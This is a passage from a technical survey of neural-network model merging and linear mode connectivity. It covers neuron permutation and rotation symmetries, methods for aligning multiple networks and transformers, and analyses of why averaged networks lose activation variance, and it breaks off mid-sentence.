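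A related problem arises when we align each pair of networks separately. If we reorder A's neurons to match B, then apply the order that takes B to C, and then the order that takes C to A, we should recover the original A. Crisostomi, Fumero and colleagues (2024) showed in *C²M³* that with pairwise weight matching, we instead get a network in a different basin from the original. Each pairwise match contains some errors, and they accumulate around the loop.

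Their method, C²M³, rules this out. It gives every network p a single reordering Pᵖ between its own order and a shared one, which they call the universe. The match from q to p is Pᵖ(P^q)ᵀ, which goes from q to the universe and from there to p. Any loop returns a network to its original order, because each step into the universe cancels a step out of it. The algorithm improves the reorderings of all layers and all networks together, then averages the networks in the universe. In effect, it searches for the set of orders that should exist if strong connectivity holds.

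The table shows the merged network's test accuracy after Crisostomi and colleagues combined five networks trained from different random starts. EMNIST is a dataset of handwritten characters, and "corrected" means the shrunken activations were repaired.

| Networks and dataset | Plain average | MergeMany | MergeMany, corrected | C²M³ | C²M³, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network, EMNIST | 3% | 86% | 86% | 87% | 87% |
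| ResNet, EMNIST | 4% | 3% | 3% | 27% | 60% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 10% | 37% | 50% | 40% | 69% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 10% | 10% | 57% | 11% | 62% |

C²M³ was the best method in every row, but much of its advantage depended on the correction. Averaging five networks still lost a good deal of accuracy, since a single ResNet-20 or VGG-16 normally gets more than 90% on CIFAR-10.

Width helped here as well, with three ResNet-20s merging without a barrier on CIFAR-10 once they were 16 times the standard width. A simpler alternative to a shared universe is to align every network with one member of the group, but the result depends heavily on which member is chosen. When Crisostomi and colleagues tried this with five ResNet-20s, one choice gave an accuracy of 65%, while C²M³ did as well as the best choice.

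Ito, Yamada and Kumagai (2025), in *Linear Mode Connectivity between Multiple Models modulo Permutation Symmetries*, also found that methods designed for two networks can fail to bring several into one basin. Their method, STE-MM, uses the loss to choose the neuron orders. It relies on a straight-through estimator, which *Git Re-Basin* had applied to pairs of networks. STE-MM keeps an adjustable set of weights, rounds it to the nearest genuine reordering of the network, and measures the loss of the merged result. It then adjusts the weights to lower that loss, as though the rounding had not happened. STE-MM takes far more computation than weight matching and needs training data.

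STE-MM produced a merged network with nearly the same test loss as the original networks, and the barriers between all pairs of reordered networks were small. The loss around the merged network also became flatter as more networks were merged. This is the most direct evidence for strong connectivity so far, because it covers every pair as well as the average of the whole group. It also suggests that some earlier attempts failed because the search missed a good reordering.

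### Matching combinations of neurons

All of these methods pair neurons one to one. But one network might use three neurons to do what another does with two, and then no reordering can match them properly. *Git Re-Basin* conjectures that the activations of independently trained networks are related by linear maps that become reorderings only in the limit of infinite width. This would explain why narrow networks are so hard to connect.

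CCA Merge, which Horoi and colleagues introduced in *Harmony in Diversity* (2024), allows such maps. It uses canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds a weighted combination of A's neurons and a weighted combination of B's neurons whose activations are as strongly correlated as possible. It then finds further pairs, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, until it has covered the whole layer. Together, the pairs for layer ℓ define a linear map T_ℓ from B's activations to A's. CCA Merge replaces B's weights W_ℓ with T_ℓ W_ℓ T_(ℓ−1)⁻¹ and averages the result with A's weights. Horoi and colleagues report that it outperformed earlier methods, including one-to-one matching, and that its advantage was particularly clear when merging more than two networks.

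The extra freedom can damage the network, because mixing neurons is not a symmetry of a ReLU network. For example, suppose we replace the two neurons of the |x| network with their sum and their difference. The input weights become 1 + (−1) = 0 and 1 − (−1) = 2, and the output weights that undo this mixing are (1, 0). Without ReLU, the new network would be equivalent to the old one. With ReLU, it outputs zero for every x, because the only neuron with a nonzero output weight has an input weight of zero. Reordering never causes such damage, because ReLU acts on each neuron separately. CCA Merge therefore changes network B slightly to match it better, and it works when the benefit of the better match outweighs the damage.

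### Networks that need no reordering

One can also try to prevent the problem by designing networks in which each neuron has a fixed role. Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, analyse designs that replace a layer's trainable weights W with

W_eff = F + D ⊙ W

where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. F and D are fixed numbers that are part of the design, so they are the same in every training run. They can, for example, hold some weights at random constants or block some connections. The neurons in a layer are then no longer interchangeable, and swapping two of them generally changes the network's output.

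Earlier work had found that such designs give LMC between independently trained networks without any alignment in some cases but not others. Bürgin and colleagues explain the difference by the inputs a layer receives, which usually vary in far fewer ways than their number of entries would allow. A neuron that is not connected to one entry may recover the same information from another, in which case two neurons with different connections can still exchange roles.

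The important factor is then the size of the weights the exchange requires, which they define as the size of the smallest weights with which a neuron can compute a given function. In an example similar to one of theirs, a layer receives four numbers. The second is always a tenth of the first, and the fourth is always a tenth of the third. Neuron 1 does not receive the third number, and neuron 2 does not receive the first. If neuron 1 is to pass on the first number and neuron 2 the third, each needs a weight of about 1. If they exchange roles, neuron 1 has to use the fourth number and neuron 2 the second, so each needs a weight of 10.

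Training usually favours small weights, so every run should give the neurons the same roles. If the copies were at full strength, the natural roles would need weights of 0.71 each and the exchanged roles weights of 1. The preference for one arrangement would then be much weaker, and different runs might settle on different ones, even though the design treats the two neurons differently.

Bürgin and colleagues call neurons identifiable when separate runs consistently give them the same roles, and they derive conditions under which a layer's representations can then be merged without alignment. Such networks have no common checkpoint, but their shared F and D act as a common reference for each neuron's role, which is a small part of what a checkpoint provides. The approach doesn't help with existing networks that lack this design.

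### What is proved

The mathematical results cover much simpler networks than the experiments do. Entezari and colleagues proved that LMC holds after reordering for untrained networks with random weights and one very wide hidden layer. With h hidden neurons and d inputs, the blended network's output differs from the average of its parents' outputs by an amount that shrinks roughly as h^(−1/(2d+4)). For MNIST images, which have 784 pixels, the exponent is −1/1572, so halving the guaranteed error would take about 2¹⁵⁷² times as many neurons. The theorem shows how width can help, by providing more candidates for each match, but it cannot explain what happens at practical sizes.

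Zhan, Li and Wu (2025), in *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity*, obtained a much better rate for ReLU networks with one hidden layer that learn to imitate another such network. For large widths m, the barrier after reordering shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, whatever the number of inputs, so quadrupling the width halves the barrier. The barrier does not fall steadily across all widths, however. Their experiments on artificial data and MNIST agreed with the theory, and more complex networks showed a similar trend.

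*Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves that a suitable reordering of neurons connects any two perfect solutions in networks of any depth, but only if the networks are linear and their weight matrices are invertible. The perfect solutions of such a network form separate pieces, depending on the sign of the determinant of each layer's weight matrix. Swapping two neurons changes the sign, which moves a solution to another piece.

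However, the connecting path may be curved, and then averaging the weights can still fail. Suppose the task is to return two numbers unchanged. Network A multiplies both numbers by 1 in each of its two layers, and network B multiplies them by −1 in each layer. Both do this perfectly, and gradually rotating the weights turns A into B while the loss stays at zero. But averaging their weights gives a network that multiplies everything by zero. If we swap B's two hidden neurons first, the averaged network still turns the input (1, 1) into (0, 0), so neither order gives LMC. None of these theorems establishes a straight path of low loss between trained networks with several non-linear layers, so the case for a shared basin in those networks still rests on experiments.

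## What does aligning two separately trained transformers take?

Reordering neurons lowers the loss barrier between transformers much less than it does between simple image classifiers. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, trained two small transformer language models from different random starts and found a loss barrier of 4.35 between them. Reordering the neurons to match their activations lowered it only to 4.04. But transformers have other symmetries besides the order of their neurons, and using these lowered the barrier to 0.41.

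### Why one order has to serve the whole network

A transformer splits its input into tokens, such as words or small patches of an image, and gives each token a vector. The vector passes through a series of layers, each of which adds to it twice. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. In each layer, several attention heads first add information from other tokens. Then a feed-forward block, made of two weight tables with a non-linear function between them, processes each token separately and adds the result. Before each step, the layer normalises the vector by rescaling it to a standard size.

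Neurons inside a feed-forward block can be reordered, as in any other network. The residual stream is less flexible because every layer adds to the same list of numbers. If the first layer writes its results in a new order, all later layers must use that order too. A transformer therefore allows only one order for the whole stream, while a simple network allows a separate one for each layer.

Verma and Elbayad (2024), in *Merging Text Transformer Models from Different Initializations*, pointed to this as a likely difficulty. They worked with five copies of BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, each trained from a different random start. They used activation matching but had to keep each attention head intact, because moving a neuron from one head to another changes what the model computes. They found the best pairing of neurons for every pair of heads, then used the resulting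 scores to pair the heads. The loss barriers were consistently lower than with plain averaging, but they did not disappear.

Imfeld, Graldi and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer Fusion with Optimal Transport*, had earlier tried soft alignment, which can match a neuron in one model to a mixture of neurons in the other. It worked better than one-to-one matching, although one-to-one matching had worked better for simpler networks. The merged models outperformed the original models by about 1%, but only after a short round of fine-tuning.

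### Four kinds of symmetry

Theus and colleagues sort the symmetries of a transformer into four classes. Reordering is a special case of each of the other three.

| Class | What it allows | Where it arises |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation | Reordering | Neurons in a feed-forward block |
| Semi-permutation | Reordering, and splitting one unit into several that share its output | Attention heads |
| Orthogonal map | Rotating or reflecting a whole vector | Residual stream under RMSNorm, a common normalisation step |
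| Invertible map | Any linear change that can be undone | Inside an attention head |

The order of the attention heads makes no difference because the layer adds up their outputs. One can also split a head into two that attend to the same tokens, with one supplying, say, 30% of the original output and the other 70%. But splitting adds a head, so if both models have the same number of heads, the heads can only be reordered.

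Inside a head, the weights W_Q turn each token's vector into a "query" and the weights W_K turn it into a "key". The dot product of one token's query with another's key sets how much information passes between them. For vectors x and y, this score is

(W_Q x) · (W_K y) = xᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K y

so only the product W_Qᵀ W_K matters. Any invertible matrix R can multiply W_Q if (R⁻¹)ᵀ multiplies W_K, because the two cancel. The same freedom exists between the head's "value" weights, which pick out the information to pass on, and the output weights that add it to the stream.

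*Training-Free Transformer Merging via Sequential Local Operator Alignment* (Maurya, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example of how averaging two equivalent attention heads can distort their scores. Suppose the heads are identical, except that the second has its query weights multiplied by c and its key weights divided by c. Both compute the same scores, but averaging their weights multiplies the scores by (1 + c)(1 + 1/c)/4. For c = 10, the merged head's scores are about three times too large, and no reordering can fix this.

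A head's freedom depends on how the model encodes word order. Many recent language models use rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys by angles that depend on each token's position. This puts a rotation between W_Q and W_K, so most choices of R no longer cancel. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) proved in *Functional Equivalence in Attention* that, apart from unusual cases, the only remaining choices rotate and rescale fixed pairs of entries. For a head with 64-entry queries, this leaves 64 adjustable numbers instead of 4,096. Rotary encoding doesn't affect the freedom between the value and output weights.

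*Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* (2025) had already used rotations inside attention layers to match models before merging them, but the rotation that matters most in the results of Theus and colleagues acts on the residual stream.

### Why the residual stream can be rotated

RMSNorm divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries. For a vector x with d entries and length |x|, the result is N(x) = √d x/|x|. Let Q be a rotation or reflection, which means QᵀQ is the identity matrix. Q doesn't change the length of a vector, so N(Qx) = QN(x).

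An attention or feed-forward step reads the normalised stream through some weights W_in, performs a computation f, and writes the result back through other weights W_out:

x_new = x + W_out f(W_in N(x))

Now rotate the token vectors at the start of the network by Q, and replace W_in with W_in Qᵀ and W_out with QW_out in every step. The step receives Qx instead of x, and produces

Qx + QW_out f(W_in Qᵀ N(Qx)) = Qx + QW_out f(W_in QᵀQ N(x)) = Q[x + W_out f(W_in N(x))] = Qx_new

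The stream is therefore rotated by Q after every step, but f receives the same numbers as before. This also holds for attention, where f depends on other tokens too, because Q rotates their vectors as well. Multiplying the final output weights by Qᵀ undoes the rotation, so the model gives exactly the same answers.

Real normalisation steps also contain trained scale factors, which one can first multiply into the next weight matrix. LayerNorm, another common type, also subtracts the vector's mean, and one can build that subtraction into the neighbouring weights too.

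Two training runs can therefore represent the same feature in different directions. If the feature is (1, 0) in one model and (0.7, 0.7) in the other, swapping the entries does not align the two vectors, but rotating one by 45 degrees does. Feed-forward neurons can't be rotated freely like this, for the same reason that mixing neurons can damage a ReLU network.

### Learned matching

Weight matching can be extended to these symmetries. For a given order of the neurons and heads, an exact formula gives the rotation that brings model B's residual weights closest to model A's. The best order also depends on the rotation, so the algorithm alternates between updating the two. As before, it only makes the weights more similar, which does not guarantee a low loss on the path between the models.

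Learned matching, the main method of Theus and colleagues, uses the loss itself:

1. Start with the rotation and the orders that weight matching found.
2. Store each as an adjustable table of numbers, and convert the tables to the nearest true rotation and the nearest true reorderings.
3. Apply these to B, which changes its weights but not its function.
4. Pick a random λ between 0.4 and 0.6, and blend A and the aligned B in that proportion.
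5. Measure the blend's loss on a batch of training data, and adjust the tables to lower it.
6. Repeat from step 2.

The method uses a straight-through estimator for the reorderings, as STE-MM does. Drawing λ from the whole range between 0 and 1 gave higher barriers, and fixing it at 0.5 gave a low loss at 0.5 but a high loss on either side. The process took 5 passes through the data for the image models, which had trained for 150 passes, and a quarter of a pass for the language models, which had trained for 5 passes.

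The table shows the loss barriers on test data. The vision transformers classified photographs from CIFAR-10 and from CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes. The language models were small versions of GPT-2 trained on a collection of books.

| Method | Vision, CIFAR-10 | Vision, CIFAR-100 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Activation matching | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
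| Weight matching | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned matching, residual stream reordered only | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned matching | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

Learned matching removed the barrier between the vision transformers. When it could only reorder the residual stream, not rotate it, it did about as well as weight matching overall, so its advantage depended on rotation. For GPT-2, a barrier of 0.41 remained, which means that the probability of the correct next token typically falls by about a third.

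Learned matching gives good evidence that a connecting symmetry exists for these networks, although it minimises the loss near the midpoint, where barriers usually peak, and so might seem to train a merged model instead of finding a connection between existing ones. It can only choose among versions of B that compute the same function, and the rotation of a 256-entry stream has just 32,640 adjustable numbers, about 1% of the number of weights in these vision transformers. The barrier also vanished on images that the alignment had not trained on.

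Such a symmetry may still be hard to find. A barrier remained even after 15 passes through the data when learning didn't start from weight matching, but vanished after one or two when it did. Learning hardly changed the order of heads and neurons, and mostly made small corrections to the rotation. Theus and colleagues take this as a sign that a better way of finding the rotation could remove much of the barrier without data. However, their models had only six layers, and weight matching is far less useful for larger ones.

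### Models with billions of weights

*Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026) applied the idea to published models, including the open language model families Pythia and OLMo. Its version, dual learned matching, adjusts both models instead of one and also searches for invertible maps inside each head. It keeps the orders of heads and neurons found by weight matching.

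Adjusting both models adds no new possibilities, because rotating A by one matrix and B by another gives the same merged function as rotating B alone by a suitable combination of the two. Adjusting both does seem to make the search easier, and it lowered the barrier for a medium-sized vision transformer from 1.05 to 0.82. The maps inside the heads mattered more, since the barrier was 1.48 without them.

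| Models | Plain averaging | Weight matching | Learned matching | Dual learned matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, small | 6.58 | 6.58 | 2.18 | 1.11 |
| Vision transformer, large | 6.47 | 6.48 | 1.23 | 0.66 |
| Pythia, 160 million weights | 6.28 | 6.04 | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| Pythia, 1 billion | 4.60 | 4.75 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 3.74 | – | – | 0.18 |
| LLaMA-style models, 1.8 billion | 7.50 | – | – | 0.55 |
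| OLMo, 7 billion | 8.10 | – | – | 1.53 |

Weight matching barely helped here and sometimes made the results worse. The learned methods helped a lot, although the large vision transformer's accuracy still fell to 69% partway along the line, from 86% and 83% at the ends. Bürgin and colleagues remark that vision transformers seem easier to align than language models. That fits the results of Theus and colleagues, but Pythia, a language model, has the lowest barriers in this table.

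There is reason to distrust the Pythia figures, because Li and Shen trained the alignment on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and measured the barrier on other text from the same collection. For the largest Pythia pair, the parents' perplexity (the exponential of the loss) was about 13, but a blend of 90% one model and 10% the other scored 9.7, far better than either parent. The alignment had evidently also adapted the blends to WikiText, which makes the barrier look smaller. The midpoint's perplexity was 15.7, so its loss was only 0.18 above the parents' average but 0.48 above the best blend's.

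The merged models also lost much of their ability on other tasks. On SciQ, a science test, the 1-billion-weight Pythia answered 84% of questions correctly, while the merged model answered 64%. On PIQA, a two-choice test of everyday physical reasoning, accuracy fell from 71% to 56%, only two points above the score from averaging without alignment. Li and Shen suggest that training the alignment on more data might help.

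The Pythia pairs may not be fully independent either. In each pair, one model trained on the original dataset and the other on a deduplicated version. *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining* compares the weights of such a pair at a size that Li and Shen did not use. Their cosine similarity was 0.993 after 1,000 training steps and 0.43 at the end. Unrelated random weights normally have a similarity close to zero, so this pair almost certainly started from the same weights. If the other sizes did too, the low Pythia barriers are weaker evidence about networks with different random starts. Sharing starting weights is rarely enough for LMC by itself, and plain averaging failed badly for Pythia, but a shared start might make the alignment easier to find.

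Tran and colleagues obtained a more negative result. Their method aligns attention heads from the weights alone, including the maps inside each head, and uses ordinary weight matching for the feed-forward blocks. When they retrained only the first attention layer from new random weights and froze everything else, LMC appeared reliably. Models retrained in full had LMC only on small datasets. On ImageNet and three large text collections, the loss barrier remained even after they tried many head orders and random seeds.

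This is consistent with Li and Shen's finding that matching by weights alone fails on large models and that getting further requires data. Tran and colleagues also do not appear to have rotated the residual stream, a step that made the crucial difference for the smaller transformers. They caution against reading their failures as proof that no straight path exists. Nobody has a complete description of a deep transformer's symmetries, and even with one there would be no general way to prove that an alignment is the best available.

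## What happens inside an averaged network?

A loss barrier shows whether an averaged network works, but not why. To find out why, we can run the averaged network and its two parents on the same photograph and compare their activations layer by layer. Researchers who did this found that an average can work in two different ways, only one of which depends on the parents having similar representations.

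### When averaging weights also averages activations

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity*, studied pairs of networks that have LMC. In nearly every layer, the averaged network's activations pointed in almost the same direction as the average of the parents' activations. They named this property layerwise linear feature connectivity (LLFC). If f_ℓ(θ) stands for the activations at layer ℓ of a network with weights θ, two networks have LLFC when, for every layer and every λ between 0 and 1, some positive number c satisfies

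c f_ℓ(λθA + (1 − λ)θB) = λf_ℓ(θA) + (1 − λ)f_ℓ(θB)

The factor c lets the activations be shorter or longer than the average, as long as they keep its direction.

Zhou and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the two sides for each test image, with λ at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. Some of their pairs were copies of a partly trained network, and others were independently trained networks with reordered neurons. The similarity was close to 1 for both kinds of pair. The parents' activations clearly differed from each other, so this result did not come simply from averaging identical activations. Independently trained networks without reordering did not have the property.

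If LLFC holds at the output layer, the averaged network's error rate is at most the sum of its parents' error rates. When both parents give the right class the highest score, so does the average of their scores. The averaged network can therefore be wrong only where at least one parent is wrong. For two parents with 5% error, the limit is 10%. This limit is loose, since averaging two networks' outputs usually gives fewer errors than either network makes alone.

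To see when LLFC holds, let W_A and W_B be the two networks' weights at some layer, and let z_A and z_B be the activations that enter it. If the averaged network has so far produced the average activations, its next step is

½(W_A + W_B) × ½(z_A + z_B) = ¼(W_A z_A + W_B z_B + W_A z_B + W_B z_A)

The first two terms apply each network's weights to its own activations. The last two are cross terms, which apply each network's weights to the other's activations. LLFC requires the total to be ½(W_A z_A + W_B z_B), so the cross terms must add up to the same amount as the first two terms. Zhou and colleagues call this condition commutativity. It is equivalent to

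(W_A − W_B)(z_A − z_B) = 0

The commutativity condition holds if the weights are equal or the activations are equal. It can also hold when both differ, if the two sets of weights have the same effect on the difference between z_A and z_B. In the experiments, the two sides of the condition were nearly equal, although the weights and activations often differed a good deal.

The other condition, weak additivity, is that applying ReLU to the average of two networks' pre-activations gives the average of their ReLU outputs. If a neuron's pre-activation is 4 in one network and 2 in the other, both calculations give 3. If the values are 4 and −2, ReLU of the average is 1, but the average of the ReLU outputs is 2. Matching neurons therefore need to be active on mostly the same examples, or at least rarely have large pre-activations of opposite sign on the same example.

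Together, the two conditions imply LLFC at every layer, with c = 1. In practice they hold only approximately, and the measured c was usually close to 1.

Commutativity could also explain why reordering works. Weight matching makes W_A − W_B small, and activation matching makes z_A − z_B small, so each reduces one factor of the product that must be zero. This may be why the two methods perform about equally well. Minimising the product itself would be more direct, but it is NP-hard.

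### Why activations shrink

Reordering often fails on deep networks even when it finds reasonable matches. *REPAIR* (Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues, 2022) traced much of this failure to variance collapse, in which activations hardly change from one input to the next, so the averaged network can barely distinguish between inputs. In an average of 35-layer networks trained on MNIST, the last layers produced almost the same activations for every image. In averaged VGG and ResNet-50 networks, the variance in the final layers fell more than tenfold.

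A short calculation shows how the collapse begins. Before ReLU, a first-layer neuron in the averaged network has the value X = ½(X_A + X_B), where X_A and X_B are the values of the matched neurons in the parents. If both have variance V and their correlation is r, then

Var(X) = ½(1 + r)V

Perfectly matched neurons have r = 1 and lose no variance. Jordan and colleagues found that r is typically about 0.4 after alignment, so the variance falls to 0.7V. The formula is exact only for the first layer, but the losses seem to build up with depth. If every layer kept 70% of the variance, less than 3% would remain after ten layers.

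Their method, REPAIR, corrects this after averaging:

1. Run both parents on some training data, and record the mean and standard deviation of each neuron's value before ReLU.
2. Run the averaged network on the same kind of data, and record the same two numbers.
3. Rescale and shift each neuron in the averaged network so that its mean and standard deviation equal the average of the parents'.

About 5,000 training examples are enough, and the correction can be folded into the existing weights, so the network does not grow.

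REPAIR raised the accuracy of the average of two aligned ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 from 66.0% to 94.1%, close to the parents' 95.5%. On ImageNet, it raised the accuracy of averaged ResNet-50s from below 1% to 56.5%, and averaged ResNet-50s of twice the width reached 64.2%. With a correction, simple networks trained on MNIST could be averaged with over 90% accuracy at up to 27 layers, compared with six layers without one.

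Jordan and colleagues also explained why earlier results disagreed. *Git Re-Basin* had found a barrier of zero between wide ResNets on CIFAR-10, whereas a more flexible alignment method had left a 16-point gap between ordinary ResNets. The results differed because *Git Re-Basin* had replaced the ResNets' usual normalisation step, BatchNorm, with LayerNorm. BatchNorm rescales activations by fixed amounts stored during training, which no longer fit after averaging. LayerNorm recalculates the scale for each input, so it partly undoes the shrinkage. At eight times the standard width, the average of two aligned ResNet-20s had an accuracy of 32.3% with BatchNorm and 90.3% with LayerNorm. REPAIR raised these to 94.4% and 93.2%.

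However, a corrected network's weights lie off the straight line between its parents' weights, so a good result does not strictly demonstrate LMC, as Jordan and colleagues acknowledge. It does show that averaging preserved most of the useful information, but at the wrong scale.

### Signals that fade and constants that remain

Shrinking would do little harm if it affected everything equally, since the class with the highest score would stay the same. *Vanishing Feature* (Qu and Horvath, 2024) argues that the harm comes from uneven shrinking. The paper divides a layer's activations into f_ℓ(0), the layer's output for an all-zero input, and f_ℓ(x) − f_ℓ(0), which depends on the input x. The second part passes through the weights of every layer and shrinks each time. The first part includes constants added by late layers, which pass through only a few layers and shrink much less.

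If averaging halves all the weights and constants in an eight-layer network without ReLU, the part of the output that depends on the input falls to 1/256 of its original size, but the constants added in the last layer fall only to half of theirs. The output is then nearly the same for every input. Qu and Horvath saw this pattern when they averaged two eight-layer linear networks trained on MNIST. The input-dependent part shrank towards zero, while the constant part grew and eventually exceeded it.

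The same reasoning explains some earlier observations. Aligning weights before averaging them preserves more of the signal because unaligned weights partly cancel. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, help because they carry early signals past the shrunken weights.

It also suggests a weakness in REPAIR, which restores each neuron's mean and therefore part of the constant. Qu and Horvath tested this on pairs of VGG-16s trained on CIFAR-10, each about 92% accurate. After activation matching, the averaged network scored 46.5% without any correction and 39.1% with REPAIR. Restoring only the scale of the activations gave 84.7%. Shrinking the constants more in deeper layers, without changing the weights, gave 82.9%. REPAIR was still the best method for networks with residual connections and on ImageNet, so the explanation is probably incomplete for those cases.

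Much of the loss starts in the early layers. Qu and Horvath kept the first eight of VGG-16's 14 layers separate and merged the rest. After they restored the scale, this hybrid reached 92.4% accuracy, slightly better than either parent. However, it is partly an ensemble and needs 20% more weights and 67% more computation than one network.

### Wide networks that need no reordering

The methods so far make two networks more alike before averaging them. In *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, Ito and colleagues instead left the neurons in their original order and made the networks wider. As width increased, the averaged network's accuracy rose steadily until it nearly matched that of the two original networks. Its loss remained too high at first, but only because its scores had become too small.

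A classifier turns its scores into probabilities with a function called softmax, which depends on the differences between the scores. Suppose both parent networks give two classes scores of 4 and 0. Softmax gives the first class a probability of 98%, and if that class is correct, the loss is 0.02. If averaging shrinks the scores to 0.5 and 0, the averaged network still chooses the correct class, but the probability falls to 62% and the loss rises to 0.47. Multiplying all the scores by 8 restores the original values. This adjustment, called temperature calibration, uses the same factor for every input. Ito and colleagues chose the factor using 20% of the test images and measured the loss on the remaining 80%.

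The table shows the barriers at the midpoint after calibration, averaged over three pairs of networks. Accuracy barriers are in percentage points. Fashion-MNIST is a set of small pictures of clothing. A simple network at 16 times the standard width has 8,192 neurons in each hidden layer.

| Network and dataset | Width | Accuracy barrier, original order | Accuracy barrier, weight matching | Loss barrier, original order | Loss barrier, weight matching |
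|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network, MNIST | 16× | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.013 | −0.003 |
| Simple network, Fashion-MNIST | 16× | 2.5 | 4.9 | 0.056 | 0.155 |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 16× | 1.3 | 7.0 | 0.066 | 0.177 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 32× | 2.7 | 5.1 | 0.087 | 0.173 |

(One barrier is slightly negative because these figures cover only the midpoint, where the averaged network did a little better than its parents.)

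In three of the four cases, barriers were higher after weight matching than with the neurons in their original order, although the results varied a lot between pairs. Randomly shuffling both networks' neurons made little difference at these widths. Some networks this wide apparently need no reordering, which complicates the evidence from very wide ResNets for the permutation conjecture.

The averaged networks still needed corrections. Besides calibrating the temperature, Ito and colleagues recomputed the BatchNorm statistics of VGG-11 and ResNet-20, as REPAIR does. These two networks therefore have LMC only in a looser sense that allows rescaling the network at each point on the line.

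### Two computations in one network

Ito and colleagues explain these results by a property they call layerwise exponentially weighted connectivity (LEWC), which a two-layer network can illustrate. The derivation omits the constants and assumes weak additivity, as the derivation of LLFC does.

Both parents receive the same input, so the first layer of the averaged network produces ½(z_A + z_B). The second layer multiplies this by ½(W_A + W_B), which gives the same four terms as before:

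¼(W_A z_A + W_B z_B + W_A z_B + W_B z_A)

Now suppose that W_A z_B = 0 and W_B z_A = 0. In other words, each network's weights send the other network's activations to zero. Ito and colleagues call this reciprocal orthogonality. The cross terms vanish, leaving

¼(W_A z_A + W_B z_B)

This is one quarter of the sum of what the parents compute at that layer, or half of their average. The factor is a quarter because averaging halves both the weights and the activations. Each further layer halves the result again, so after ℓ layers the averaged network outputs the sum of its parents' activations divided by 2^ℓ. For any λ, LEWC is the property that

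f_ℓ(λθA + (1 − λ)θB) = λ^ℓ f_ℓ(θA) + (1 − λ)^ℓ f_ℓ(θB)

At the midpoint, the averaged network's final scores are smaller versions of an ensemble's, so it makes the same predictions as the ensemble. Calibration restores the scale. Away from the midpoint, one parent network soon dominates. In a four-layer network with λ = 0.6, network A has about 84% of the influence on the result.

The constants this derivation leaves out would also have to shrink. For LEWC to hold exactly, layer ℓ's constants must equal the sum of the parents' constants divided by 2^ℓ. At the midpoint, this is the same depth-dependent correction that Qu and Horvath tried on VGG-16.

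Adding two idle neurons to the network that computes |x| gives a concrete example. Let network A have input weights (1, −1, 0, 0) and output weights (1, 1, 0, 0), and let network B have input weights (0, 0, 1, −1) and output weights (0, 0, 1, 1). Both compute |x|, but with different neurons. Their average has input weights (½, −½, ½, −½) and four output weights of ½. For x = 3, its hidden activations are 1.5, 0, 1.5 and 0, so it outputs 1.5, which is a quarter of the sum of A's and B's outputs and half the correct answer. Weight matching would move B's two working neurons onto A's before averaging. The average would then be identical to A and output 3 without rescaling.

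The experiments agree with this account fairly well. As networks got wider, the cross terms became smaller relative to the other terms in every layer after the first. The averaged network's final scores also pointed in nearly the same direction as the ensemble's. Activations shrank exponentially with depth in the simple networks, as LEWC predicts, but not in VGG-11 and ResNet-20, presumably because BatchNorm compensated.

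Measuring only the midpoint cannot distinguish LEWC from LLFC, because LLFC's definition ignores the length of the activations. Ito and colleagues therefore also tested commutativity, which failed badly in almost every layer unless they reordered the neurons. Commutativity and reciprocal orthogonality cannot both hold in a working network. Commutativity makes the cross terms add up to W_A z_A + W_B z_B, while reciprocal orthogonality makes them zero, so together they would make the averaged layer output zero.

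Lower sensitivity to weight changes in wide networks may help explain the pattern, but it does not fully account for it. Ito and colleagues moved a trained network in a random direction by the distance between two independently trained networks. In wide networks, this barely changed accuracy or activations, whereas the activations of two independently trained networks were much less alike. Insensitivity also would not explain why the averaged network's scores need rescaling.

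### The role of low-rank weights

Reciprocal orthogonality requires each network to leave some of a layer's directions unused. A low-rank weight matrix responds to only a few of the possible directions in its input and sends the rest to zero. If network A's activations use few directions and network B's weights respond to few, the two sets of directions can easily be orthogonal in a wide layer. If B's weights responded strongly to every direction, A's activations would always interfere. Earlier work by some of the same researchers found that the rank of trained weights shrinks relative to layer width as networks get wider.

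Low rank seems to help with weak additivity too. In the wide networks, most neurons received inputs close to zero, and the strongly active neurons of the two networks overlapped less as width increased. When a neuron is strongly active in one network and receives almost no input in the other, applying ReLU before or after adding the inputs gives nearly the same result. Size also contributes, since even for two long vectors of normally distributed random numbers, applying ReLU before or after adding them gives results with a cosine similarity of about 0.93. The similarities in the wide networks were higher than that, so size alone cannot explain them.

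Training settings have a large effect on rank. Weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step, tends to lower it. Most of these experiments used a fairly strong weight decay of 0.003. When Ito and colleagues reduced it to 0.0001, the averages of VGG-11s and ResNet-20s had large barriers, and both conditions for LEWC failed. (One sentence in the paper's appendix gives the opposite relationship for wide networks, which looks like a slip.)

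Switching the training algorithm to Sophia, a second-order method that also uses the curvature of the loss, produced more accurate networks but higher barriers, though the researchers did not adjust the other settings to suit it. Width therefore makes this kind of connectivity possible, but only if training leaves much of the width unused.

### Reordering to avoid interference

If networks can be averaged because they do not interfere, it makes sense to look for neuron orders that reduce interference. Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai (2026), in *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality*, did this. For each hidden layer, their method looks for the reordering P of network B's neurons that minimises the average over inputs of

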